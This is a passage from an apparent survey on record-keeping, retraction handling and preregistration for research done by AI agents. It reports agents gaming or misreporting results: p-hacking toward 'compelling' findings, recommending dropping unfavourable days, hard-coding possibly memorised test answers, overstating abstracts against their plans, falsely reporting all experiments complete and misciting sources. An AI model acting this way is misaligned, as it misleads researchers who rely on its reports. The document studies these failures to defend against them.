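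### Who should write the record?

Software should write as much of the record as possible, because both people and agents leave gaps. Penkov and Shen traced 26 values that people had typed into their notebook. Thirteen matched what the notebook's software extracted from the attached files, four differed, and nine had no counterpart. None of the 26 linked to a file, because the notebook had no field for a link.

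Agents using the same notebook named the source file for every number they reported, but they wrote it in ordinary text and left the result fields empty. A person could follow these references, but a program could not easily search or recheck them. Penkov and Shen then changed the notebook to store each value with its source file, the version of the program that read the file, and any formula. In two later studies recorded by agents, every stored value had its provenance, and rereading the files gave the same values.

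In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a research assistant from their company that keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses and decisions, while the application logs the agent's actions and fingerprints the files they touch. The agent has no tool for writing to this log, and Brueckner and colleagues argue that a record the agent could write would not be evidence about the agent. The application can mark each file that the notebook cites as current, stale or unverified. The log does not yet cover the software environment, so a rerun might still fail because a program library has changed.

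Software should also copy the record whenever a claim moves. The small models that Cao and Dou tested in chains sometimes lost part of the record when they had to copy it themselves. In chains of a single model, 84% to 94% of outputs kept the whole record at each step, and in the chain that mixed models the share fell to 65% at one step. If losses at different steps were independent, only about 60% of records would stay intact through a five-step chain of one model.

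### What research systems disclose today

Most research systems publish too little for outsiders to write such entries. Of the 24 systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% release code and 71% release prompts, but only 38% release random seeds or execution records, and fewer may release both. Sixteen systems (67%) disclose how they selected their results. That figure is less certain, because a second reader who classified ten of the systems from their abstracts agreed with the first on selection only 60% of the time, compared with 90% for released materials.

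Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs. Even if it does, an outsider without B's seeds and run records could not tell whether B's scores came from that code or how many runs B left out.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, is an example of better practice. It comes with a file that lists the command for reproducing each headline claim. The release also includes one row of data for every run and, for two of its three studies, every version of the code the agents delivered.

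### Errors that survive a complete record

A's entry for the learning rate could be entirely accurate even if the claim was false. The entry would show that A had trained the network only once at each setting, but a reader would have to notice this and see why it matters. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a proposal for earth science, therefore combines provenance with separate tests of the computation. Before an agent's code runs, a program checks it for known faults, such as results typed into the code or map averages that ignore differences in area. The program finds only the kinds of fault its developers anticipated.

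Agents may also misreport their reasons. Wang and colleagues note that a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored item it never mentions. If B had taken 0.003 from A-1 but called it standard practice, the needs line would be empty. The log would still show that B had read A-1, so a second agent could examine every source that B read but did not list as needed.

The log would not help if B had learned the value in training, perhaps from a since-retracted paper, because B would not have read a source for it during the project. B could still list the learning rate as an untested assumption. Recording the model and its version would also help, because other claims by the same model may share the error.

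Agents have to make the record before anyone knows which parts will matter. If only one claim in a hundred ever needs tracing, a record made just for that purpose saves work when making it for each claim takes less than a hundredth of the work of reconstructing a claim's history later. Recording seeds, file names and fingerprints probably takes little enough work. Keeping complete logs may take too much, and the release of *Identical Runs, Different Results* leaves out 43 gigabytes of them.

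Liu and colleagues try to reduce the work of record-keeping with a program that extracts the record from the conversation between researcher and agent after each session. This works only if an agent takes part throughout the project. Waiting to create the record until someone needs it is risky, because nobody can recover a seed or a list of abandoned runs that the agent never saved. A store could require the short fields for every claim and delete a claim's full logs only if no other claim depends on that claim after some months.

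## What should happen to later results when an earlier one is retracted?

When a store retracts a source, it should keep a later claim in use if at least one of the claim's support sets does not include that source. It should mark the other dependent claims as unsettled until an agent rechecks them. Computer scientists had worked out most of this rule by 1986. In a 2026 test, it removed nearly all the contamination left by a retraction while losing little sound work. But the rule needs a correct list of dependencies, and language models often get such lists wrong.

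### Deleting too little and deleting too much

If a store deletes only the retracted claim, false claims built on it stay in use, as happened after many retractions of papers by human researchers. But deleting every downstream claim would also remove those that have other support.

Suppose agents have tested a new method for training neural networks. Source X is a set of runs on images, and source Y is a separate set of runs on text. Five claims rest on them:

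| Claim | What it needs | Support sets | After retracting X | After retracting Y as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The method speeds up training on images | X | {X} | Falls | |
| 2. It speeds up training on text | Y | {Y} | Stands | Falls |
| 3. It speeds up training on at least one kind of data | 1 or 2 | {X}, {Y} | Stands | Falls |
| 4. It speeds up training on both | 1 and 2 | {X, Y} | Falls | |
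| 5. The standard method is not always the fastest | 3 | {X}, {Y} | Stands | Falls |

When the store retracts X, claims 1 and 4 fall. Deleting only claim 1 would leave claim 4 in use with half its evidence gone. Deleting everything downstream of X would also remove claims 3 and 5, which Y still supports. If the store later retracts Y, claims 2, 3 and 5 fall too. If it retracted Y first, claims 2 and 4 would fall, and claims 1, 3 and 5 would fall once it retracted X.

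A result that loses its support when an earlier one is retracted may still be true, and the retraction itself may be a mistake. Marking the result as unsupported is therefore better than deleting it, because the mark can be removed if the support is restored.

### Truth maintenance

A program that updates beliefs in this way is called a truth maintenance system, and Jon Doyle described one in 1979. It records the immediate reasons for each belief, as the second column of the table does, and labels the belief "in" or "out". When a premise changes to "out", the program checks the beliefs that depend on it and relabels any that have no valid reason left.

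Johan de Kleer's version of 1986 records the smallest sets of starting assumptions that suffice for each belief, like the third column. The program then does not have to retrace any reasoning after a retraction. If a claim has support sets S₁ to Sₘ and D is the group of retracted sources, the claim stands if:

Sᵢ ∩ D = ∅ for at least one i

In words, at least one support set has no source in common with D.

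The program builds a new claim's support sets from those of the claims it depends on. If either of two claims is enough, the new claim gets the support sets of both. If both are needed, each new set combines one set from the first claim with one from the second. The number of sets can therefore grow quickly, and a claim that needs ten others, each with two separate support sets, has 2^10 = 1,024. A store can save space by keeping only a few of the smallest sets. It may then withdraw a claim unnecessarily, but it will never keep one that should be withdrawn.

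Tracing support back to the original sources also reveals circular support. Suppose claims P and Q cite each other and both depend on the same experiment. After the store retracts that experiment, each claim still appears to be supported by the other, but neither has a support set because no remaining source leads to it.

### What language models change

In the older systems, the program that derived a belief also recorded the reason, so the record was exact. A language model has to write its own account of what a claim depends on, and that account may be wrong.

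With an ordinary program, one could avoid such accounts by removing the retracted source, rerunning everything and comparing the results. But a language model may produce something different each time it runs, even if nothing has been retracted.

*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) measured both problems using 300 abstracts of cancer papers, 61 of which journals had retracted. Claude Sonnet turned the abstracts into a knowledge graph, a network of statements about named things such as genes and diseases. The model extracted 2,784 claims, labeled 165 pairs of names as synonyms, and wrote 59 summaries. A conventional program then added 21,373 logical consequences, for a total of 24,381 items.

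Choudhary built the graph twice from the same 300 abstracts. The two versions differed by 29,475 items, counting every item that appeared in only one of them, and shared no summaries. Leaving out the 61 retracted papers changed only 6,248 items. Comparing rebuilt graphs could not reliably show what the retraction had changed, because the random variation was nearly five times as large as the effect of leaving those papers out. Reusing the model's earlier answers would reduce the problem, and using a program that always gives the same output for the same input would eliminate it.

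Choudhary instead had the model write a "receipt", a list of support sets, for each item as it created the item. After a retraction, a program compares these sets with the retracted papers. This takes at most 21 milliseconds for the whole graph and requires no further calls to the model.

To test the receipts, Choudhary showed the model only the surviving evidence and asked it five times whether it would reach the same conclusion. An item counted as alive if the model answered yes at least four times, and as dead if it answered yes at most once. Choudhary then ran 300 searches and counted a search as contaminated if its top ten results included a dead item. The table also covers a second kind of withdrawal, which removed every statement that used a type of relation judged unsound.

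| What the store does | Contaminated searches after the retraction | After withdrawing a type of relation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| Deletes only the extracted claims | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Follows all receipts | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follows receipts, but deletes every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Deletes everything downstream | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most such systems today delete only the extracted claims. Doing so achieved little because most of the contamination was in the consequences and summaries.

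Deleting everything downstream of a retracted result did surprisingly well. It lost at most 1.6 percentage points of the sound items that searches should have returned, compared with 0.2 points or less for the policies that used receipts. The gap would probably be wider in a store where more claims have independent support.

### One receipt for each sentence

The model's receipts were much more accurate for decisions that two names meant the same thing than for summaries. Receipts for those decisions agreed with the test in 68% of cases after the retraction and 85% after the other withdrawal, compared with only 33% and 36% for summaries. Every wrong summary receipt kept a summary that should have been dropped.

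The cause was that the system treated the evidence for any one sentence in a summary as enough to support the whole summary. The model had listed the evidence for each sentence, and the system stored these lists as alternatives instead of requiring all of them. A four-sentence summary could therefore be kept when only one of its sentences still had evidence.

When Choudhary asked for a separate receipt for each sentence, agreement rose to 100% and 88%. The store could then delete individual sentences and keep the rest, which saved 33 of the 35 affected summaries. Under this instruction, the model also wrote 857 sentences of about seven words instead of 181 of about sixteen. The shorter sentences make simpler claims that are easier to support correctly, which probably explains part of the improvement. The receipts for the whole graph cost about 30 cents to write.

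The real retraction affected only seven summaries, so the first percentages are imprecise. In ten further simulated retractions, 41% of the summary receipts wrongly kept a summary, compared with 18% for decisions about names. Summary receipts were also less reliable in a second graph, built from 150 US Supreme Court opinions, and when Claude Opus 5.5 built the first graph.

A more serious limitation is that the test measures what the model would conclude rather than what the sources support. If the model learned a retracted finding in training, it may still reach that conclusion after the paper is removed, and the test will count the item as alive. Choudhary proposes that people check the affected items against the sources, but nobody has done this yet.

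### Three other ways to handle a retraction

Three other teams built systems that pass a retraction on to dependent records. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for agents in general, as does *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose system is called Tether. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger specifically for research claims.

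| System | What it does when support fails | Where the dependencies come from | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMI | Gives dependent records a weaker status | The researchers supplied them | 300 questions about facts that had changed |
| Tether | Marks earlier approvals as unsettled | A language model notes them when it stores an approval | 720 simulated requests to publish software and other items |
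| AutoResearch's ledger | Recalculates each claim's status and blocks statements that rest on failed claims | Someone has to declare them | 815 simulated revisions |

PACMI gives each record in an agent's memory one of four statuses. For example, an agent might record that a hotel has rooms, recommend the hotel for that reason, and plan a trip around the recommendation. When the hotel sells out, the first record becomes "superseded", the recommendation "needs verification" and the plan "historical only". The agent can still answer questions about what it used to believe. PACMI answered all such questions correctly, compared with 42% for a rival method that lost this information by rewriting outdated memories.

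PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions, and the best rival made 29. Most of the gain came from a step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Removing a separate step, which passes the change on to dependent records, raised PACMI's errors from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Each test case had only six memories, so the agent usually saw the new fact even without that step. Dependencies may matter more in a large store, where the same search is unlikely to return both the retraction and the affected claim.

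Tether's test was designed around that situation. In one example, an agent approves a software library that uses an AI model signed with a digital key. Many conversations later, a notice arrives that the key has been revoked, but it doesn't mention the library. The agent's record that the library passed was true when written, and the notice doesn't contradict it.

Agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had a failed dependency further up the chain. With Tether, they published 0.3%. Each time an agent reads an approval, Tether searches the whole store for failed dependencies and shows the approval as unsettled if it finds one. The agent then checks the item again. Tether took 37% fewer checks than verifying every item each time. Marking all approvals as unsettled after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

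Marking claims as unsettled also makes the choice between deleting too much and too little less drastic, because an unnecessary mark leads to one extra check, whereas an unnecessary deletion loses the claim. When checks take little effort, as with rerunning stored code, a store can therefore mark claims generously.

AutoResearch's ledger uses support sets in de Kleer's sense, and adds premises that a claim needs regardless of which set supports it. The ledger applies each retraction to a private copy of the records and updates everything that depends on the retracted result. It then saves all the changes together or cancels them all, so that no agent reads half-updated records.

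When every dependency was recorded correctly, the ledger found all the claims that should be withdrawn in the 815 simulated revisions and no others. A version that recorded each link separately, without support sets, found only 20.5% of them. A third version, which flagged every downstream claim, also flagged 30% of the sound claims that had alternative support. The team generated both the claims and the correct answers, so these results show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules fit real research.

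The team also replayed 13 real corrections to scientific software, and the ledger handled all of them, though the developers had again declared the dependencies themselves. A claim in the ledger can depend on evidence but not yet directly on another claim, so the ledger could not record that agent B's claim about network designs depends on agent A's claim about the learning rate.

### Missing and false dependencies

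Kumar and colleagues removed links from the simulated records to measure how much the ledger relies on those records. With 5% of the links missing, 17% of the statements that should have been blocked stayed in use, and this rose to 24% with 10% missing. These shares are larger than the shares of missing links because a single missing link can leave a claim, and everything derived from it, unblocked.

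When every "and" dependency was recorded as separate links, 57% of the invalid statements stayed in use, even though no link was missing. The same mistake spoiled the summary receipts in Choudhary's study.

Tether also depends on complete records. In its main test, the user stated each dependency in the conversation where the agent approved the item, and the model recorded 99.8% of them. Agents published 9.4% of the items that had a failure further up the chain when the dependency came up in an earlier conversation, and 22.1% when it came up later. Almost all of these mistakes involved a link missing from the records. A research agent should therefore record what a claim needs while making the claim, as the needs line in B's entry requires.

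False links did less harm in Tether than in the ledger. In Tether, an item fails if anything it depends on fails, so an extra link leads at most to an unnecessary check. In the ledger, an extra link can be mistaken for alternative support and keep an invalid claim in use. Adding 10% false links left 23% of the invalid statements in use. A store should therefore require more evidence to record that either source is enough ("or") than to record that both are needed ("and"). If an agent is unsure whether a second source would be enough on its own, it is safer to list both as necessary.

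Two support sets may also share a hidden fault, such as the same leaked test data or the same language model. The ledger cannot record this, so it would keep a claim because of the second set even if the reason for retracting the first applied to both. Whoever retracts a source should therefore state why, so that others can look for the same fault elsewhere.

### Finding a replacement for a fallen claim

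Once a store has marked a claim as unsettled, someone has to work out what is true instead. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested these two steps separately, using simulated personal records and conclusions such as a list of a person's important contacts, defined as people they had met often enough in recent weeks.

In one test, the person changed some of these definitions. A memory system that detected none of the changes gave the right answer for 7.5% of the affected conclusions. Another detected nearly every change and used a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, to recompute the answers, but only 6.7% were right. Detecting the changes helped only when the repair was reliable. When an exact calculation replaced the model's attempt, all the repaired answers were right.

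A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did much better. When the records themselves changed, it correctly repaired 92% of the affected conclusions if it saw every relevant record, and 50% if it saw only a selection. Even the small model did far better when it wrote a program to calculate the answer than when it read the records and answered directly.

This kind of repair works well for research claims based on code. If A's claim that 0.003 is the best learning rate fails, an agent can rerun B's stored script at the correct rate and replace B's numbers. It should not ask a model to estimate how B's conclusion would change.

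New records can also undermine a claim even if nothing has been retracted. A claim that a method is the best in the store depends on every other method there, including those added later. Xu and colleagues found that a memory that monitored only the records cited for a conclusion missed 17% of the conclusions that ordinary updates had changed. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant after the model had written the conclusion. For such claims, the needs line should specify a search, such as "all runs of this network", instead of a fixed list of runs.

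### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Retraction is much easier when every result states its assumption. An example from mathematics is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns a problem called 3-SAT: deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs exponentially many steps, at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

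Nobody had proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), but researchers used it to prove conditional theorems of the form "if ETH holds, then problem X has no fast algorithm". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that there are hundreds of these theorems, if not thousands.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. The theorems that assume ETH are still true, because they only state what would follow from it, but they no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions. Those conclusions may still be true, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out.

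Some of the later results are false. For example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that solving Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, must take time exponential in the number of points. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the new algorithm leads to one for Vertex Cover that is faster than this limit allows.

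Other conclusions have only lost their support. For example, the new algorithm doesn't give a faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Many conclusions survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues replaced ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, SH rules out an exponent such as n^0.99 but allows the one OpenAI achieved. They then proved a general rule for converting the old theorems. If a known translation turns a 3-SAT problem of size s into a target problem of size at most about s^b, then SH rules out any algorithm for the target problem with an exponent of L^(1/b − ε), where L is the size of the target problem and ε is any fixed number above zero.

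For example, the translation has b = 2 for the problem of finding a round trip through every point of a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. ETH had ruled out every exponent that grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of points. SH still rules out n^0.49, but not √n / log n. Researchers can apply this rule to the published translations without proving each theorem again.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovered some of the old results from a different assumption. The new assumption is, roughly, that the difficulty of finding k mutually connected points in a network cannot be confined to a factor that depends only on k. In six of Molter's seven new results, the exponent matches the one derived from ETH, under an extra technical condition. Some conclusions that lost their support from ETH therefore now depend on both the new assumption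 and that condition.

Both new supports are also unproved assumptions. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that ETH was one of several central conjectures in the field disproved within a few weeks, and argues that this makes results that don't rely on such assumptions more valuable. Brunner and colleagues also discuss which weaker hypotheses could replace SH if it fails.

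The practical effect of a retraction depends on how the claim was used. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is faster than trying every possibility only when a problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store. An engineer who relied on ETH only to predict that large 3-SAT problems would remain slow to solve in practice has no reason to change plans because of this algorithm.

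The affected theorems are easy to find because ETH is stated as an assumption in each one. Research agents could write their claims in the same form. For example, B could have deposited the claim that design 1 beats design 2 if 0.003 is the best learning rate for both. When A's claim failed, a search for that condition would have found B's. However, a proof that needs ETH doesn't work unless its author states the assumption, whereas B's experiment produces a score whether or not B mentions where the learning rate came from.

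## Does preregistration help when experiments are automated?

Preregistration limits selective reporting by recording the hypothesis and analysis plan in advance. Agents in InnovationEval reported selectively when they submitted only their best runs. Preregistration probably helps in automated research too, provided that the agent does not keep the record itself, but there is little direct evidence for this. It also does not fix faulty code or leaked test data.

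### How repeated tries turn noise into findings

If an agent runs m independent tests on pure noise at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m, or 64% for 20 tests.

Choosing the best score on a test set has the same effect. Suppose an agent tries many versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on the same 500 questions. Chance typically shifts each score by about two percentage points, so the highest score is usually the result of luck.

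| Versions tried | Chance of at least one "significant" result | Average number of "significant" results | Average best score on the 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 70.0% |
| 20 | 64% | 1 | 73.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 | 75.1% |
| 500 | Practically 100% | 25 | 76.2% |

On 500 new questions, the winner would score 70% on average. The table assumes the versions succeed and fail independently. Similar versions tend to get the same questions right, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

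Agents may also fit a test set more directly. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents could run up to 30 experiments to reduce an error score on recordings of Quran recitation. The three runs with GPT-5.5 reached an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for the three with Claude Opus 4.8. But the GPT-5.5 programs contained dozens of hard-coded numbers, some of which may be memorised answers, while the Claude programs contained none.

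In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The share of runs in which an agent reported a significant result ranged from 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98%. Picking the best of about 15 independent tests would produce the lower rate, and picking the best of about 76 would produce the higher one. Some agents corrected for the number of tests, but this did not solve the problem, because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

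The request for a compelling finding encouraged this, but people do make such requests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company whose staff use an agent to analyse product experiments. Some asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, and in several sessions the agent itself recommended removing unfavourable days. The company now audits finished sessions for such searches.

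### What registered reports changed in human science

For a registered report, the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals now offer this format.

In 2021, Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites this as evidence that registered reports eliminate publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results.

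Part of the gap may come from the choice of topics. Researchers who know that a journal will publish a negative result are freer to test riskier hypotheses, and they may choose registered reports for claims they already doubt. Careful researchers may also prefer the format. But the choice of topics cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, studies with a power of 0.9 would support only about 90% of them. The 96% rate in those papers therefore suggests that some negative results went unreported.

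A comparison within parapsychology, the study of alleged abilities such as telepathy, also suggests that topics are not the whole explanation. *Registered reports* examined 60 papers from a journal that offered an early version of the format. In the registered papers, 8.4% of 131 tests were significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in the others. The type of ability studied did not explain the difference. The lower figure is statistically compatible with the 5% expected if no such abilities existed.

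Preregistration alone may do less than registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. In a comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, the share of positive results was almost the same (69% and 68%). The preregistered studies had larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect, but adjusting for sample size did not reveal a difference. Much of the benefit of registered reports may therefore come from early acceptance, which removes the reward for a positive result.

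### A label that also needs a check

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* on how to make psychology findings replicable. UC Santa Barbara described it as proof that this was possible, saying that laboratories at four universities had discovered and replicated 16 new findings over six years, using preregistration and large samples.

The journal retracted the article in 2024. A critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer had led to an investigation of more than seven months, according to *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024). The retraction notice cites a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim" (quoted in *An own-goal in replication science*, 2024), although the article had said that these were preregistered. The notice also says the researchers chose outcome measures and analyses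 with knowledge of the data.

The retraction concerns the article's main claim, that good practices had made the 16 findings highly replicable. It does not show that any of the findings is false. A reader who trusted the word "preregistered" could not have noticed the problem without comparing the article with the registered plans.

A shared store should therefore attach preregistration to individual claims rather than whole papers. For each claim, the agent making it could cite the line of the preregistered plan that announced the test, and another agent could check that the plan contains that line and predates the results. This check would take an agent minutes.

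### Experiments on agents and experiments by agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, offers a preregistration template. It covers experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, such as tests of whether language models negotiate as people do. Vaid's preregistered experiments on copied shortcuts were of this type. The template does not cover agents that register their own research, though many of its requirements would also suit them.

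To demonstrate the need for a template, Vaccaro studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. The measured effect ranged from below zero, meaning estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. Typical human values are 0.3 to 0.6. Depending on which versions they reported, researchers could have concluded that language models show strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

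The template requires the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the statistical tests and the rules for excluding answers. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while preparing the study. A plan can have several stages if researchers set the rules for moving between them in advance. For example, they can commit to using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

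When an agent is the researcher, the preregistered plan should also include its model and instructions, since another model might choose a different analysis. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, registered both, along with limits on time and computing. Fujimura gave an agent running on GPT-6.1-Sol a broad area, new technology applied to societal problems, and let it choose its own questions. A critic agent commented on the candidate questions, and a reviewer agent from another company reran the finished study.

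Fujimura made a pilot run, then preregistered five more and promised to report every run. After seeing the results of three, Fujimura changed the plan to count the pilot as one of the five and cancelled the last run. The final series therefore has four preregistered runs and one pilot. Fujimura disclosed this in the paper as a deviation, so readers can judge whether knowing the results influenced the decision.

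This registration covered Fujimura's evaluation of the system, but the agent also had to record plans for its own experiments before running them. In one run, the agent investigated whether data from satellite images helped match similar wetlands. It had planned control tests with scrambled data and written a rule for qualifying its conclusion if the controls did as well as the real data. The controls did as well, but the agent didn't follow the rule in the abstract of its first draft. The reviewer compared the draft with the plan and objected, and the agent changed its conclusion to say that it had not established a benefit.

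In another run, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that gave different results. The reviewer caught this too. A plan makes such omissions easier to find because the reviewer can compare the write-up with the list of planned conditions. It could also have helped catch the error when an agent reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, since an earlier plan would have included the four that never started.

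Fujimura's runs do not show how much the plans improved the research, because every run had a plan. They also used only one research model, and nobody reviewed the final versions of the papers.

### A protocol for a shared store

Agent A could have registered the learning-rate experiment with a plan like this:

```
Claim to test     For this network, a learning rate of 0.003 gives
                  a higher score than 0.001.
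Runs              Seeds 1-10 at each rate, 20 runs in all
Measure           Accuracy on sealed test set T after 50 epochs
Analysis          compare_rates.py, version 1, deposited with plan
Supported if      Mean difference is above 0 and p is below 0.05
Crashed runs      Repeat once with the same seed, then report
Tried before      One run at each rate, on development data
Added by store    Time, fingerprint of the plan, agent's model
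```

The store would then handle the experiment in five steps:

1. **Time-stamped plan.** The store records when it received the plan and keeps a copy that the agent cannot alter.
2. **Acceptance before results.** Another agent reviews the plan. If the plan is good enough, the store commits to publishing the result as prominently if it is negative as if it is positive.
3. **A log of all runs.** The platform that supplies the computing time records every run, including crashed and abandoned ones.
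4. **Locked evaluation data.** The platform tests the finished networks on data that the agent has never been able to read.
5. **Disclosed deviations.** The agent lists every departure from the plan, with the reason and whether it already knew any results.

With ten seeds at each rate, A would probably have found that 0.001 was better. If A had still reported only the lucky run, the other 19 runs would have been in the log.

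Reviewing the plan first also lets reviewers correct a design before the agent spends computing time on it. In every run, Fujimura's critic changed how the agent compared or measured something. In a study of crop diversity, for example, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its estimates with the same map, so the map's errors would have affected both. After the critique, it used farmers' declarations instead. The Station already requires agents to file proposals before starting a project, but its reviewer accepts or rejects papers after seeing the results.

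Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a version of the locked data. The agent writes code to improve a model, and the system removes the test data from the environment where this code runs. A separate program then tests the finished model with a fixed statistical method. In an attack test, the agent's code could not read the hidden file even when it had the exact location. This protection works only for private data, because a model may have memorized a public dataset or may get it from a software library. Sargsyan has tested the isolated environment only on its own and has not yet connected it to the rest of the system.

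### Can an agent run first and register afterwards?

An agent could try a hundred analyses, choose the best one and then register it as a plan. Vaccaro answers that researchers must disclose their pilot work, and that lying about it risks their reputation. An agent may have no reputation to lose, so a store needs a log that the agent does not write.

Even an honest agent may keep a faulty log. In three of Fujimura's runs, the software shortened the agent's conversation to save space, and the agent mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one. It extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took all times from a separate management agent's records.

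A platform's log records only what happens on the platform, so it would miss any experiments an agent ran first on another computer. Locked data protect against this, because an agent that tries many versions elsewhere cannot tell which one will score well by luck on questions nobody has seen. The data store must still limit how often an agent can test against the locked data, or they become an ordinary test set.

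*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes another solution for studies that use a language model to measure something. In one of the paper's tasks, a model judges from food diaries which of two days had fewer calories. Researchers register their prompt and settings, then use the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model had not been released when they registered, they cannot have adjusted the prompt to suit it.

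Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies, in two tasks where the true effect was zero. A combination that produced a false effect with one model usually did not produce one with the next model (in 17 of 23 cases in one task and 32 of 44 in the other). In their own preregistered test, the false effect failed to recur in 6 of 7 cases.

The remaining failures partly reflect a low threshold. In the diary task, an effect counted if the model chose the second day at least 53 times out of 100, and a model choosing at random would do that 31% of the time. A stricter threshold would let fewer false effects through, but the wait for a new model is a greater difficulty for research agents. It averaged 14.5 days, in which an AgentRxiv laboratory could write about 250 papers.

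### Does a plan leave room for exploration?

Agents often have to look at data before they know what to ask, and some discoveries come from results that nobody expected. Preregistration allows this but requires the agent to label such a finding as exploratory until a planned test on new data confirms it. In Fujimura's five papers, the agents labelled 54 of 83 claims as exploratory.

A shared store could therefore let agents deposit exploratory claims freely but label them as exploratory wherever other agents read them. Other agents could use these claims as ideas, but an agent that wanted to use one as a premise, as B did with the learning rate, would first register a test of it. The same labels could also support a separate remedy, replication before reuse.

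Vaccaro argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try. The argument responds to a passage Vaccaro quotes from Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs one dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro's argument seems right for claims that others will build on, but a log is probably enough for an agent's private exploratory runs.

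Gunsilius and colleagues suggest a correction for analyses that had no plan. Once the agent has finished, they reset it and run it again many times on random parts of the data. They then compare how often it chooses the same analysis overall with how often it does so when that analysis looks at least as favourable as in the original. The ratio of the second rate to the first, λ, corrects the p-value, which is the probability of getting such a strong result if there is no effect:

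corrected p = λ × p

For example, suppose the agent chooses an analysis in 20% of all reruns, but in 50% of the reruns where that analysis looks favourable. λ is then 2.5, which raises a p-value of 0.03 to 0.075, so the result is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. It requires many reruns of the agent and does not account for a person who rewrites the instructions after seeing the results.

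### When a plan is too vague to bind

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, showed how much freedom a reasonable-looking plan can leave. They gave agents the same data and question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, but told some to believe it does and others to believe it does not. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and selected one to report.

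The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs, even after the researchers had scrambled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reported analyses. Deciding in advance exactly which quantity to estimate did not eliminate the gap between agents assigned different beliefs, because the agents could still choose which countries to include and what to adjust for.

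A plan should therefore include the analysis code, as A's plan does, and the agent should run this code on made-up data before registering the plan. A store could also test whether a plan is specific enough by having two other agents write the analysis from the plan's text alone. If their analyses give different results on the same made-up data, the plan is not specific enough.

Even an exact plan covers only one of many defensible analyses. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of them with a rule for combining the results. Miao and colleagues use agents to generate thousands of analyses and calculate how extreme a reported result is compared with the results of those analyses. The logs also record which analyses each agent tried and discarded. One run of 100 analyses cost about $1.68, so a store could afford such runs for widely used claims.

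### Error budgets for long sequences of tests

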